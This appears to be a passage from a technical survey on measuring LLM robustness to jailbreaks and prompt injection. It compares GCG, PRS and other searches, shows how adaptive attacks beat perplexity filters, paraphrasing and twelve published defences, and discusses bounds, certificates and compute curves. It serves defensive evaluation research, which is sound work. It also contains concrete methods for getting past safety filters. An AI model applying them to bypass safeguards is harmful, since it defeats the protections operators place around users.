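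None of these experiments limits an image attack to as few bits as a text attack on the same safety-trained model. An experiment could do this by dividing an image into 299 blocks and letting the attacker only brighten or darken each block by a fixed small amount. The image would carry as much information as a 20-token suffix, but the gradient would still be a good guide to each choice. If this attack succeeded where text attacks failed, capacity could not be the reason. If it failed, the million extra bits available to ordinary image attacks would probably explain much of their success.

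## What a failed search shows about robustness

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, because anyone can run the model on the input and check. A failed attack proves much less, since the search may have missed an input that works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

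Attacks through images and embeddings give only indirect evidence of whether a text search missed a working attack. A more direct test is to run the same search on a problem known to have a solution. If the search usually fails there too, its failure on the real problem is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Cases with known solutions

Carlini and colleagues built such a test for GPT-2. They put many different token sequences in front of short texts from Wikipedia, trying every possible sequence when there were few enough and a million random ones otherwise. Some texts have nearly the same continuation whatever comes before them. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket instead.

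The target in each case was the rarest continuation, and the attack had to find a sequence that produced it. A brute-force search had already found one, so every case had a solution. Any other sequence that produced the target also counted as a success.

The eight sets of test cases differ in how many tokens the attacker gets (2, 5, 10 or 20) and in the length of the target, which is always a one-in-a-million continuation. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, first with the original number of tokens and then with more.

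| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times the tokens, ARCA found less than a third of the solutions. Random guessing might have done as well. GCG tests 256,000 sequences in its original setting. If one sequence in a million works, that many random sequences would include a solution about 23% of the time. The comparison is rough because ARCA may have tested far fewer sequences. A known-solution test is easier to interpret if it includes a random search that tries the same number of sequences.

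### From a failed search to a degree of belief

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Let $r$ be the probability, before the search, that the model is robust, meaning that no allowed input works. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds a working input if there is one. A search cannot succeed on a robust model, so after a failure

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{failed search}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)(1-d)}$$

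Suppose there are 1,000 robust models and 1,000 vulnerable ones, and the search has ARCA's detection rate of 11.1%. It fails on all the robust models and on 889 of the vulnerable ones. Of these 1,889 models, 1,000 are robust, so a failed search raises the probability that a model is robust from 50% to only 52.9%. A search with a detection rate of 99% would fail on only 10 vulnerable models, and the probability would rise to 99%.

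| Detection rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 50.8% | 10.3% |
| 11.1% | 52.9% | 11.1% |
| 30.6% | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 91.7% |

The starting probability that a defence is robust also matters. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 published image defences they examined, so 50% would have been a generous starting point for a new defence of that kind.

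Repeating a weak search provides less evidence of robustness than independent searches would, because runs of the same algorithm tend to miss the same solutions. If the runs were independent, about 40 failures at a detection rate of 11.1% would raise the probability of robustness from 50% to 99%, but repeated runs of one algorithm raise it much less. Failures of several different algorithms are better evidence.

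The formula is also the same for all vulnerable models, although common weaknesses are easier to find than rare ones. If one suffix in 10,000 works, 256,000 random suffixes will almost certainly include one that does. If one in ten million works, the chance is 2.5%. A failed search can therefore be strong evidence that a model has no common weakness, but almost no evidence about rare ones.

### Why the 11.1% does not carry over

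The 11.1% figure is for ARCA on GPT-2 with one-in-a-million targets. ARCA succeeded on the same model in 84% of cases when the target was a toxic phrase. On LLaMA, ARCA succeeded in 61% of cases when its tokens came after the user's question and in 2% when they came before it.

Carlini and colleagues ran the test only on GPT-2 because brute force required too much compute on larger models. They argued that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on safety-trained models, which are harder to attack. That argument is reasonable for ARCA and GBDA, but the test did not measure a detection rate for GCG, which appeared shortly afterwards.

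The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition, was a similar test that included GCG. The organizers fine-tuned a model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten secret triggers. Contestants received all 100 targets but the triggers for only 20, and had to find triggers for the other 80 with at most two days of computation on an A100. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its output matched the target.

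| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 |
| ARCA | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 |
| GBDA | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.052 |

These scores measure the similarity of texts, so they are only rough detection rates. If they were exact, a failed search would raise the probability of robustness from 50% to 51.8% with the published GCG code and to 98.7% with the winning team's version. A failed GCG search is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the researchers report how they tuned GCG.

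The winning score probably overstates how well GCG finds natural weaknesses. Most contestants came close to a perfect score, and even simple evolutionary algorithms could produce the targets. Contestants also had information that an ordinary attacker lacks. One team found that a search converged much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target. The team used the triggers the organizers had provided as starting points and added each new one it found.

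The triggers that contestants found were rarely the planted ones. The best score for matching the planted triggers was 0.167, while random sentences of a similar kind scored between 0.14 and 0.17. This doesn't matter for a test of robustness, because any input that works is a weakness, but it does matter to an auditor who wants to know what someone has hidden in a model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether these searches suit that purpose. Maloyan and colleagues add that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it may be possible to plant triggers that no efficient search can find, though researchers had demonstrated this only for toy models. The detection rate for such a trigger would be practically zero, so a failed search would not be evidence that the trigger is absent.

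The starting point of a search affects how well it does in other tasks too. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) used GCG to reconstruct 100 known prompts from documents that a model had written in response to them. From its usual start, GCG did about as well as GPT-4 by guessing the prompts. It did much better when it started from GPT-4's guesses.

A test case should also resemble the real task. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) tries to recover the exact input that produced a model's output. It tested GCG but left out GCG's many later variants because they are specific to attacks on safety training. A test with arbitrary outputs could therefore underrate those variants.

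Finally, the defence itself can lower the detection rate. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used the word "purple" as a harmless stand-in for dangerous output. As the researchers fine-tuned and adversarially trained their models, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handwritten starting suffix to succeed. Each suffix took an average of 12 hours on an A100. A detection rate measured on an undefended model may therefore be too high for the defended one.

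### Image defences that hid the gradient

Image researchers had already learned that a defence can make an attacker's search fail without removing the weakness. A model shows gradient masking if its gradient is useless to an attacker although adversarial images still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. The seven defences masked gradients through operations without a usable derivative, randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

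One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, turned pixels into something like tokens. It replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 became 1111110000. The designers attacked it with a gradient method for discrete inputs and reported 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by keeping the real encoding in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass.

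PEZ uses nearly the same method on tokens but achieves little against chat models. This is probably because neighbouring tokens can have very different effects, whereas neighbouring brightness levels have effects similar enough for a smooth function to describe the encoding well.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence designed to destroy the gradient by setting all but the strongest signals in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to the image altered which signals the defence kept, so the loss was almost flat in places and jumped between them, and the gradient described only the flat part around the current image. The designers had claimed 50.0% accuracy for their adversarially trained version. The attackers found a useful direction by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. ARCA similarly averages over random tokens.

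Almost all of the 13 defences in that study had already faced an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defence. But the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own defence. A failed adaptive attack is therefore also weak evidence of robustness unless the attack is a good one.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed a known-solution test for such attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Carlini and colleagues later modelled their own test on this one, which has four steps for each test image.

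1. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
2. Sample some images well inside the norm ball and others on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly, so that every boundary image is a known adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, along with a random search that makes about as many queries.

An attack passes the test if it finds a solution in at least 95% of cases. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. In one of them, the attack succeeded in only 4% of cases. Its failure against the real defence should therefore have raised the probability of robustness only from 50% to 51%. The researchers then found an error in the evaluation's code. After they corrected it and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack solved every test case, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

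Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the designers had given a sound attack the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the test was so easy that random search solved more than 75% of the cases. A test can also be so hard that a good attack fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search still does much worse.

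### Which warning signs carry over to text

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an image defence is masking its gradient. Most of them assume that the gradient would be a good guide for an attack without the defence. The gradient is often a poor guide over tokens, so some of the signs appear even in models without gradient masking.

On images, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses, the model may be masking its gradient. With text, both can happen on ordinary models. For example, random search slightly beat GCG on Llama 3 when given about the same time. With a text model, such a result shows that the gradient-based attack alone would overstate the model's robustness, not that the model is masking its gradient. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds of attack.

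Another sign of a weak attack is that its success rate does not rise when it may change the image more. The larger norm ball contains the smaller one, so a competent attack should do at least as well in it. The closest equivalent for text is a longer suffix, but Jain and colleagues point out that this enlarges the search while the number of tests stays the same. When they made GCG favour readable text, its success rate was 34% with 5 tokens, 52% with 10 and 32% with 20. Adding compute is therefore a better check than adding tokens. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the limited budget caused some of the failures.

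An image attack with no limit on the change should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the picture with any other. If it fails, that suggests the attack is faulty. A failed text attack doesn't show this, since a model might refuse a request whatever the suffix. The test does work for attacks on embeddings, which is why Schwinn and Geisler use an unlimited embedding attack as a sanity check.

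The remaining sign, that one large step works better than many small ones, has a close equivalent in token search, where more steps lead to fewer successes. A search that saves its best suffix can't end with a higher loss because it ran longer, so when this happens, either the code is faulty or a lower loss no longer means a better attack.

Numerical problems also occur in text. In the *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* tests, compressing the models' weights to save memory seems to have weakened GCG, although nobody intended this as a defence. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a GCG variant with a different loss function that reduces vanishing gradients in the softmax.

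Robustness is hardest to judge when a defence uses randomness. One image defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers said it was computationally impossible to attack many such changes at once. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random changes and lowered the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Wang, Bao and colleagues tried the same averaging on text classifiers defended by randomly swapping synonyms, inserting adverbs, replacing words with a language model, or translating the text into another language and back. It barely raised the attack's success rate, which they took as further proof that the defence was robust. But they suggest that the result differs from images partly because of the search space and the optimization process, which make the attack harder without making the model more robust. Their conclusion would be much better supported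 if the same attack could find known solutions despite the randomness.

### When a costly search counts as security

Someone who runs a chatbot may not need to know whether a working suffix exists, because the system is secure in practice if finding one takes more compute than any attacker will use. Jain and colleagues defend a version of this view. They propose limiting the attacker to as many model evaluations as GCG originally used, and argue that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the compute an attack needs. They add that researchers can't simulate attackers at all without some limit on compute.

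One paper tested a perplexity filter that checks ten tokens at a time, and added a penalty to GCG's loss to steer it toward suffixes the filter would accept. At the largest penalty where the attack still worked at all, only 20% of the suffixes passed the filter. An image attack could probably have beaten both the model and the filter easily.

On this view, a failed search measures practical security directly. Suppose an evaluator runs the attackers' best method, with the attackers' budget, on 100 typical requests and never succeeds. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%. The evaluator doesn't need to test whether the method finds known solutions, because real attackers would miss the same solutions it misses.

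This reasoning requires the evaluator to know the combined budget of all attackers. If one search in 100 succeeds, an evaluator who runs 100 searches has a 37% chance of seeing no success. Attackers who run 500 searches between them have a 99% chance of at least one success.

The attacker's budget also has to be small, and GPU time is too cheap to ensure that. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, a full GCG run of 77 minutes on an A100 costs about $2.60. A defence that made the search 1,000 times as expensive would raise this to about $2,600, which would discourage a curious user but not a criminal group with a valuable target.

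Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's compute. They regard two defences as equally robust even if an attack takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. *The Attacker Moves Second* is less strict and accepts that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, but it does not count a few days of GPU time as that kind of difficulty. A GCG run takes about $10^{17}$ operations, while trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes about $3 \times 10^{38}$ attempts. Jain and colleagues list as an open question whether attacks on language models can be proven to require a minimum amount of computation.

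The cost argument also depends on every attacker having to run a new search. If one suffix works for many requests, the first attacker runs the search and everyone else can copy the result. Xiao and colleagues optimized suffixes on Llama 2 and then tried them on other models without further optimization. Suffixes from their broader search succeeded in 78.7% of cases on Llama 2, 86.0% on Qwen2, 82.2% on Yi and 75.0% on Vicuna. Ordinary GCG suffixes also did better on Qwen2 than on Llama 2, which suggests that Qwen2 was easier to attack. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, by contrast, describes transfer between different models as still weak. Reuse on the same model is much more dependable, which is enough to undermine the cost argument for a widely used system.

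Better algorithms can also reduce the compute a successful attack needs. In the same experiments by Xiao and colleagues, ordinary GCG succeeded on Llama 2 in only 43.7% of cases, so changing the search nearly doubled the success rate on the same model. A company can update a hosted model when a better attack appears, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Jain and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the weakness of text optimizers might not last. A budget in GPU hours also leaves out human attackers, and *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that experts still routinely find attacks where automated methods have failed.

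Whether a new attack could disprove a robustness claim therefore depends on the claim's wording. The next algorithm could disprove "No attacker with $10^{17}$ operations can break this model", but "GCG failed on these 100 requests with $10^{17}$ operations each" will remain true because it only reports a past result.

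## How robustness estimates changed when searches improved

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that read as gibberish, as GCG's suffixes usually do. In 2023 it seemed to work even against attackers who knew about it, but later searches got past such filters in most attempts. Estimates for many other defences changed similarly. Since the defences had not become weaker, much of their apparent robustness had come from the weakness of the early searches.

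### The perplexity filter in 2023

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

A long prompt can hide a short run of gibberish from a perplexity filter. Suppose 90 tokens have a probability of 1/10 each and the last 10 have a probability of 1/50,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only 23, but that of the last ten tokens is 50,000. Jain and colleagues therefore tested two filters, one that checks the whole prompt and one that checks ten tokens at a time. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard set of harmful requests, so every request passed without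 a suffix. With a GCG suffix, at most 1% passed either filter on any of the five models tested.

An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, almost all suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the ten-token one. With a larger $\alpha$, the suffixes became readable but stopped working, so GCG could not make them both readable and effective.

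The ten-token version of the filter also rejected 9% of harmless instructions on average, and 16% with one of the models.

Two other defences changed the prompt instead of blocking it. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt first, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10%. Randomly splitting tokens into smaller pieces lowered the success rate only to 52%, and it made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix.

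Paraphrasing looked less secure once the attacker had the paraphraser's weights. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find an input that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, output all ten tokens of an attack string. GCG could therefore already defeat paraphrasing in 2023, but the ten-token filter still stopped most of its suffixes.

### The same filter against later searches

Some researchers responded to the filter with attacks that write readable prompts, such as PAIR, BEAST and the diffusion attack. Others constrained token search to prompts that pass the filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches under the same rule in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

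Their rule uses a table of word-piece pairs instead of a neural network. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text and estimated the probability of a token from the one before it:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{C(w_{i-1}, w_i)}{C(w_{i-1})}$$

Here $C$ is a count. If "hot" occurs 1,000 times and "hot dog" 50 times, "dog" has a 5% probability after "hot". They added one to every pair's count so that no unseen pair would have a probability of zero. A prompt breaks the rule if any eight tokens in a row have a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text stays below.

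The table is the same for every target model, so it allows comparisons between models. Looking up a pair also takes almost no compute. Checking each candidate with a filter based on a large model takes more, so a search with a fixed budget can fail even if many working prompts would pass the filter.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to consider only candidates that satisfied the rule. They tested the attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests, using a system prompt that told each model to be safe. Of the five attacks, PRS is a random search that puts its suffix inside a handwritten template, and AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that produces readable prompts. This AutoDAN is different from the gradient-based search of the same name that Paulus and colleagues used.

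| Attack | Average, no filter | Average, adapted to the filter | Llama 2 7B, adapted | Llama 3.1 8B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 63% | 96% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 24% | 7% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 0% | 2% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 2% | 3% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 5% | 6% |

The filter reduced the success of PRS and GCG to nearly zero when they weren't adapted to it. Once adapted, both did better on average than the attacks designed to write readable text. The filter rarely blocked the readable attacks, but they seldom worked on these models even without it. Part of PRS's lead over GCG probably comes from the template rather than from the search.

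Which model looks safer also differs between the last two columns. An evaluator who used only GCG would conclude that Llama 3.1 was more robust than Llama 2, and one who used only PRS would conclude the reverse.

Boreiko and colleagues then retested the ten-token neural filter from 2023. On Llama 2 and 50 requests, adapted PRS succeeded 62% of the time with the filter, compared with 90% without one, and the median attack took about seven times as much compute. Their own table-based filter also lowered the success rate to 62%, but the attack took only 1.5 times as much compute as without a filter. The neural filter's main additional effect was therefore to increase the compute the search needed.

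A stricter filter stops more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 95% of ordinary text passed instead of 99.9%, it was difficult to get PRS's success rate above 25% on Llama 2. But rejecting one in 20 ordinary texts may be too much for a public service, and even the lenient threshold rejected 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

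In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimated even lower robustness for a whole-prompt perplexity filter. Their attack, I²-GCG, keeps GCG's loop of testing swaps but drops the gradient and runs every test on the complete defended system. On 50 requests to Llama 3 8B with the filter, it succeeded 99.3% of the time within 500 steps. To find out which parts mattered, they changed one at a time and ran each version for 100 steps.

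| Version of the attack | Success rate against the filter |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 88.0% |
| Selects swaps by gradient | 42.7% |
| Starts every search from the same suffix | 36.0% |
| Ignores changes in how the text splits into tokens | 9.3% |
| Optimizes against the model without its filter | 8.0% |

The defence was the same in every row, but it would have appeared to stop 12% or 92% of attacks, depending on the search. Two of the largest differences came from how accurately the search reproduced the real system, not from how it chose token swaps.

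The gradient result fits the mixed evidence from undefended models. A filter that only accepts or rejects a prompt has no useful gradient, so the swaps that look best according to the language model's gradient may be ones the filter blocks. But the effect is uncertain, because the gradient version's success rate ranged from 4% to 82% over three runs.

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The ten-token filter is harder to pass than the whole-prompt one. Chen and colleagues also counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, which is a more lenient test than the trained judge Boreiko and colleagues used. But the trend is clear, and the later studies attacked models with stronger safety training than Vicuna.

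The attacker's knowledge made as much difference as the algorithm. The filtered model refused all 50 requests when Chen and colleagues optimized the suffixes against Llama 3 without the filter, but none when they included the filter in the search. A filter may protect a company for a while if attackers know nothing about it, but the 50 refusals don't measure how well the system resists someone who can test against the filter.

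### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* repeated this exercise for 12 published defences. The original papers had tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose searches that used little computation, and mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The new study chose and adapted a search for each defence and used far more computation.

It used four kinds of attack. The first used reinforcement learning. A language model proposed a prompt, received the defended system's response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case and updated the attacker's weights between them. The second was a genetic search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The third was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the fourth was GCG.

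Eight of the defences protect AI agents from prompt injection. The researchers tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent handles messages, travel and office work. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the genetic search for two of the models and seven of these defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
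|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the actions from the two runs. The other four defenses are separate detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe.

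In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. A test that used only this attack would have given a perfect score to every defence and also to the undefended model.

Some defences reduced the search's success rate. PIGuard lowered it from 100% to 71% on Gemini, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting had almost no effect on Gemini but lowered the success rate considerably on GPT-5 Mini. The researchers expect that more parallel runs would raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini. Each figure comes from a single run per case, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

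On Gemini, the median successful search took only 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort needed against the stronger defences.

The eighth defence, Meta-SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the search reached 96%. The study used reinforcement learning to attack the remaining four defences. These attacks succeeded every time against StruQ, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and always bypassed the detector Data Sentinel, whose designers had reported almost no missed attacks. Against RPO, which adds an optimized safety prompt, they succeeded on 98% of harmful requests.

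It also succeeded on 100% of requests to a model protected by circuit breakers. Embedding attacks had reached the same rate against such models a year earlier, but they used vectors that no user can type, so it was unclear whether any text could do the same. A better text search showed that text could match that rate against this defence.

The researchers tested gradient search only once, running GCG against the RPO defense. It succeeded on 96% of requests, two points below reinforcement learning. They still called gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommended searching directly over text. This single comparison doesn't show that either method is much better than the other. RPO is also a weak test, because the same types of attack worked with and without it.

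As a group, people did better than the genetic search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while one run of the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. When an automated attack fails against a new defence, it is therefore still worth having skilled people test the defence, and its designers are well placed to start.

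### An attack as an upper bound

Worst-case robustness is the share of requests for which no allowed input breaks the system. An attack can only overestimate it. If a search breaks 70 of 100 requests, at most 30 are robust, and a better search may break some of those too. The estimate from any attack is therefore an upper bound:

$$\text{worst-case robustness} \;\leq\; 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

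The bound assumes that the judge counts successes correctly. It becomes exact when an attack succeeds on every request, because robustness can't be below zero. Chen and colleagues came close to this for four defences that treat a given prompt the same way every time. These were the perplexity filter, two defences that add safety text or examples to the prompt, and one that adds an optimized safety prefix. Across three models, none of the four kept more than 2% of the requests safe.

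Chen and colleagues' attack did much worse against defences that randomly change the prompt before the model reads it. Llama 3 still refused between 64% and 82% of the requests, depending on the defence. They doubt that these defences are so robust. They expect working suffixes to exist for most requests, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request appears to ask for. Randomness makes each test noisy, which makes the search harder, as it did with image defences.

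### A certificate as a lower bound

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an input will alter a system's decision. The share of inputs with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on worst-case robustness.

Chen and colleagues calculated certificates for a detector that flags harmful requests. Let $f(z)$ be the detector's score for a prompt $z$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Randomized smoothing replaces this score with an average over random changes to the prompt:

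$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[f(z)\right]$$

One version masks each token with probability $\beta$. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens of a harmful request, the masking hides all $d$ replacements with probability $\beta^d$, and the detector then receives the same input it would have received from the original request.

The other cases, in which at least one replaced position stays visible, have a total probability of $1 - \beta^d$, so they contribute at most that much to $g(x)$. The rest of $g(x)$ comes from cases that are the same for both prompts, which gives

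$$g(x') \;\geq\; g(x) - (1 - \beta^d)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the detector flags 99.5% of the masked copies of a request. If the attacker replaces two tokens, the masking hides both in 1% of the copies, so the detector must still flag at least $0.995 - 0.99 = 0.5\%$ of them. With three replaced tokens, the bound is below zero and provides no guarantee.

A guarantee of 0.5% is useful only if the system treats such a low average as a warning. Chen and colleagues set the detector's threshold at 0.000046, so it flags any request whose average score is at least that high. They chose this value by testing harmless prompts, but they did not independently measure how many other harmless prompts it would block. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certificate to zero tokens in their tests, because with one replaced token, the formula guarantees that $g(x')$ is at least 0.1 only if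 $g(x)$ is exactly 1. No number of samples can establish that $g(x)$ is exactly 1.

A GPT-4o detector had an average certificate of 2.02 replaced tokens with the low threshold and a version of the method that replaces tokens at random instead of masking them. The certificate could hardly be much larger for these short requests. The researchers judged by hand that, on average, about two tokens can change anywhere in a request before it may lose its harmful meaning, at which point a detector that matched human judgment would have to stop flagging it.

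In a setting closer to a suffix attack, the attacker could replace only tokens after the first ten of the original request, including added padding. With a $\beta$ of 0.25, a Llama 3 8B detector had an average certificate of 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. These certificates do not cover inserted or deleted tokens.

Even if the detector flagged all million sampled copies, the masking formula would certify at most 7 replaced tokens with these settings, so the certified lower bound for 20 tokens is zero. With masking, Llama 3 still refused 80% of requests under the strongest attack with a 20-token suffix. The true refusal rate against the best possible 20-token attack could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%. This range is only a rough guide, because the 80% comes from a chat model's answers and the certificate covers a detector's decisions.

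Improving either bound alone is unlikely to close the gap soon. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is the best possible when only the detector's average score on the original request is known. A tighter certificate would need more information, such as how the detector responds to several related prompts. Tightening the other bound would require an attack that works better under random changes.

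### Success as a curve against compute

A single success rate describes one budget. If $c_i$ is the compute an attack uses before it first breaks request $i$, and is infinite if it never does, the success rate with a budget $C$ is

$$S(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[c_i \leq C\right]$$

The resulting curve rises with $C$. In Chen and colleagues' test of the perplexity filter, it rose from 88.0% after 100 steps to 99.3% after 500.

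Conclusions about a defence can depend on the size of the attack used to test it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a search model before and after adversarial training. A small attack kept 8 candidate texts, tried 8 variants of each and ran for up to 128 steps. A larger one kept 16 candidates, tried 16 variants of each and ran for up to 512 steps, which allowed up to 16 times as many variants in total. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the small attack's success much more than the larger one's.

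*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes such curves as a standard, with effort measured in total arithmetic operations. Unlike a count of queries, this puts a handwritten template, a language-model attacker and a gradient search on the same scale. The study found that larger models take much more compute to attack with gradients but are hardly better protected against templates, which take little compute. Attackers can also avoid much of the compute for a gradient attack by optimizing on a smaller model and sending the result to the larger one. Some models that looked robust by number of queries failed when the study counted compute.

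A single curve for all requests can still hide categories of harm where a model is easier to break. In the same study, the compute needed to break a given model varied by a factor of up to about five between categories. Evaluators should therefore also plot each category separately, especially those where a single success would do the most damage.

### Several answers to each prompt

Most attacks on chat models use their compute to find a prompt and then generate only one answer to it, even though a prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that generating that answer takes less than 0.01% of the compute in a standard GCG attack.

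The attacker can divide a budget $B$ between improving the prompt and sampling answers. If each of $T$ search steps costs $c_{\text{step}}$ and each of $N$ answers costs $c_{\text{answer}}$, the limit is

$$T\,c_{\text{step}} + N\,c_{\text{answer}} \leq B$$

Skipping one GCG step that tests 512 candidates of about 100 tokens each frees enough compute to sample roughly 150 answers of 250 tokens. Beyer and colleagues tried different ways of dividing compute between optimization and sampling, using five attacks on four open models. Sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute, or reached the same success rate with up to 100 times less compute. It could also change which model looked safest.

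They found that many optimization methods hardly changed how harmful the sampled answers were, so much of the success came from repeated attempts. This supports earlier evidence that RAILS gained more from checking many suffixes than from improving its loss.

In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty kept the prompt fixed and sampled many answers. The success rate rose as they sampled more answers and as those answers became more varied. By selecting for variety during sampling, they matched large-scale random sampling with 8% to 29% of the compute. Varying both the prompt and the answers found more kinds of failure than varying either alone.

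Repeated sampling makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because every extra answer is another chance for a false success. Evaluators should check by hand the answers that decide a result, as *The Attacker Moves Second* did. They should also report success rates for both a single answer and many answers, because a prompt that works every time poses a different risk from one that works once in a hundred tries.

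### Baselines and known solutions

Papers that introduce a new attack often compare it with older ones at their default settings, which may exaggerate the improvement. *Claudini* asks researchers either to compare their attack with older ones that AI agents have tuned, or to give their own attack the same tuning. It also proposes that a new defence should at least withstand attacks designed by such agents before anyone accepts that it is robust. The agents in *Claudini* needed the target's weights, so this test is feasible for open models, but only the developer or a tester with special access could run it on a closed system.

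The study's task of forcing ten random tokens can also serve as a test with a known solution. GPT-5.5 used a shortcut, starting from the target tokens, and reached a loss of 0.04 on Qwen2.5, while untuned GCG reached 7.62. Low-loss suffixes therefore existed for these targets, and most of GCG's remaining loss came from its failure to find them.

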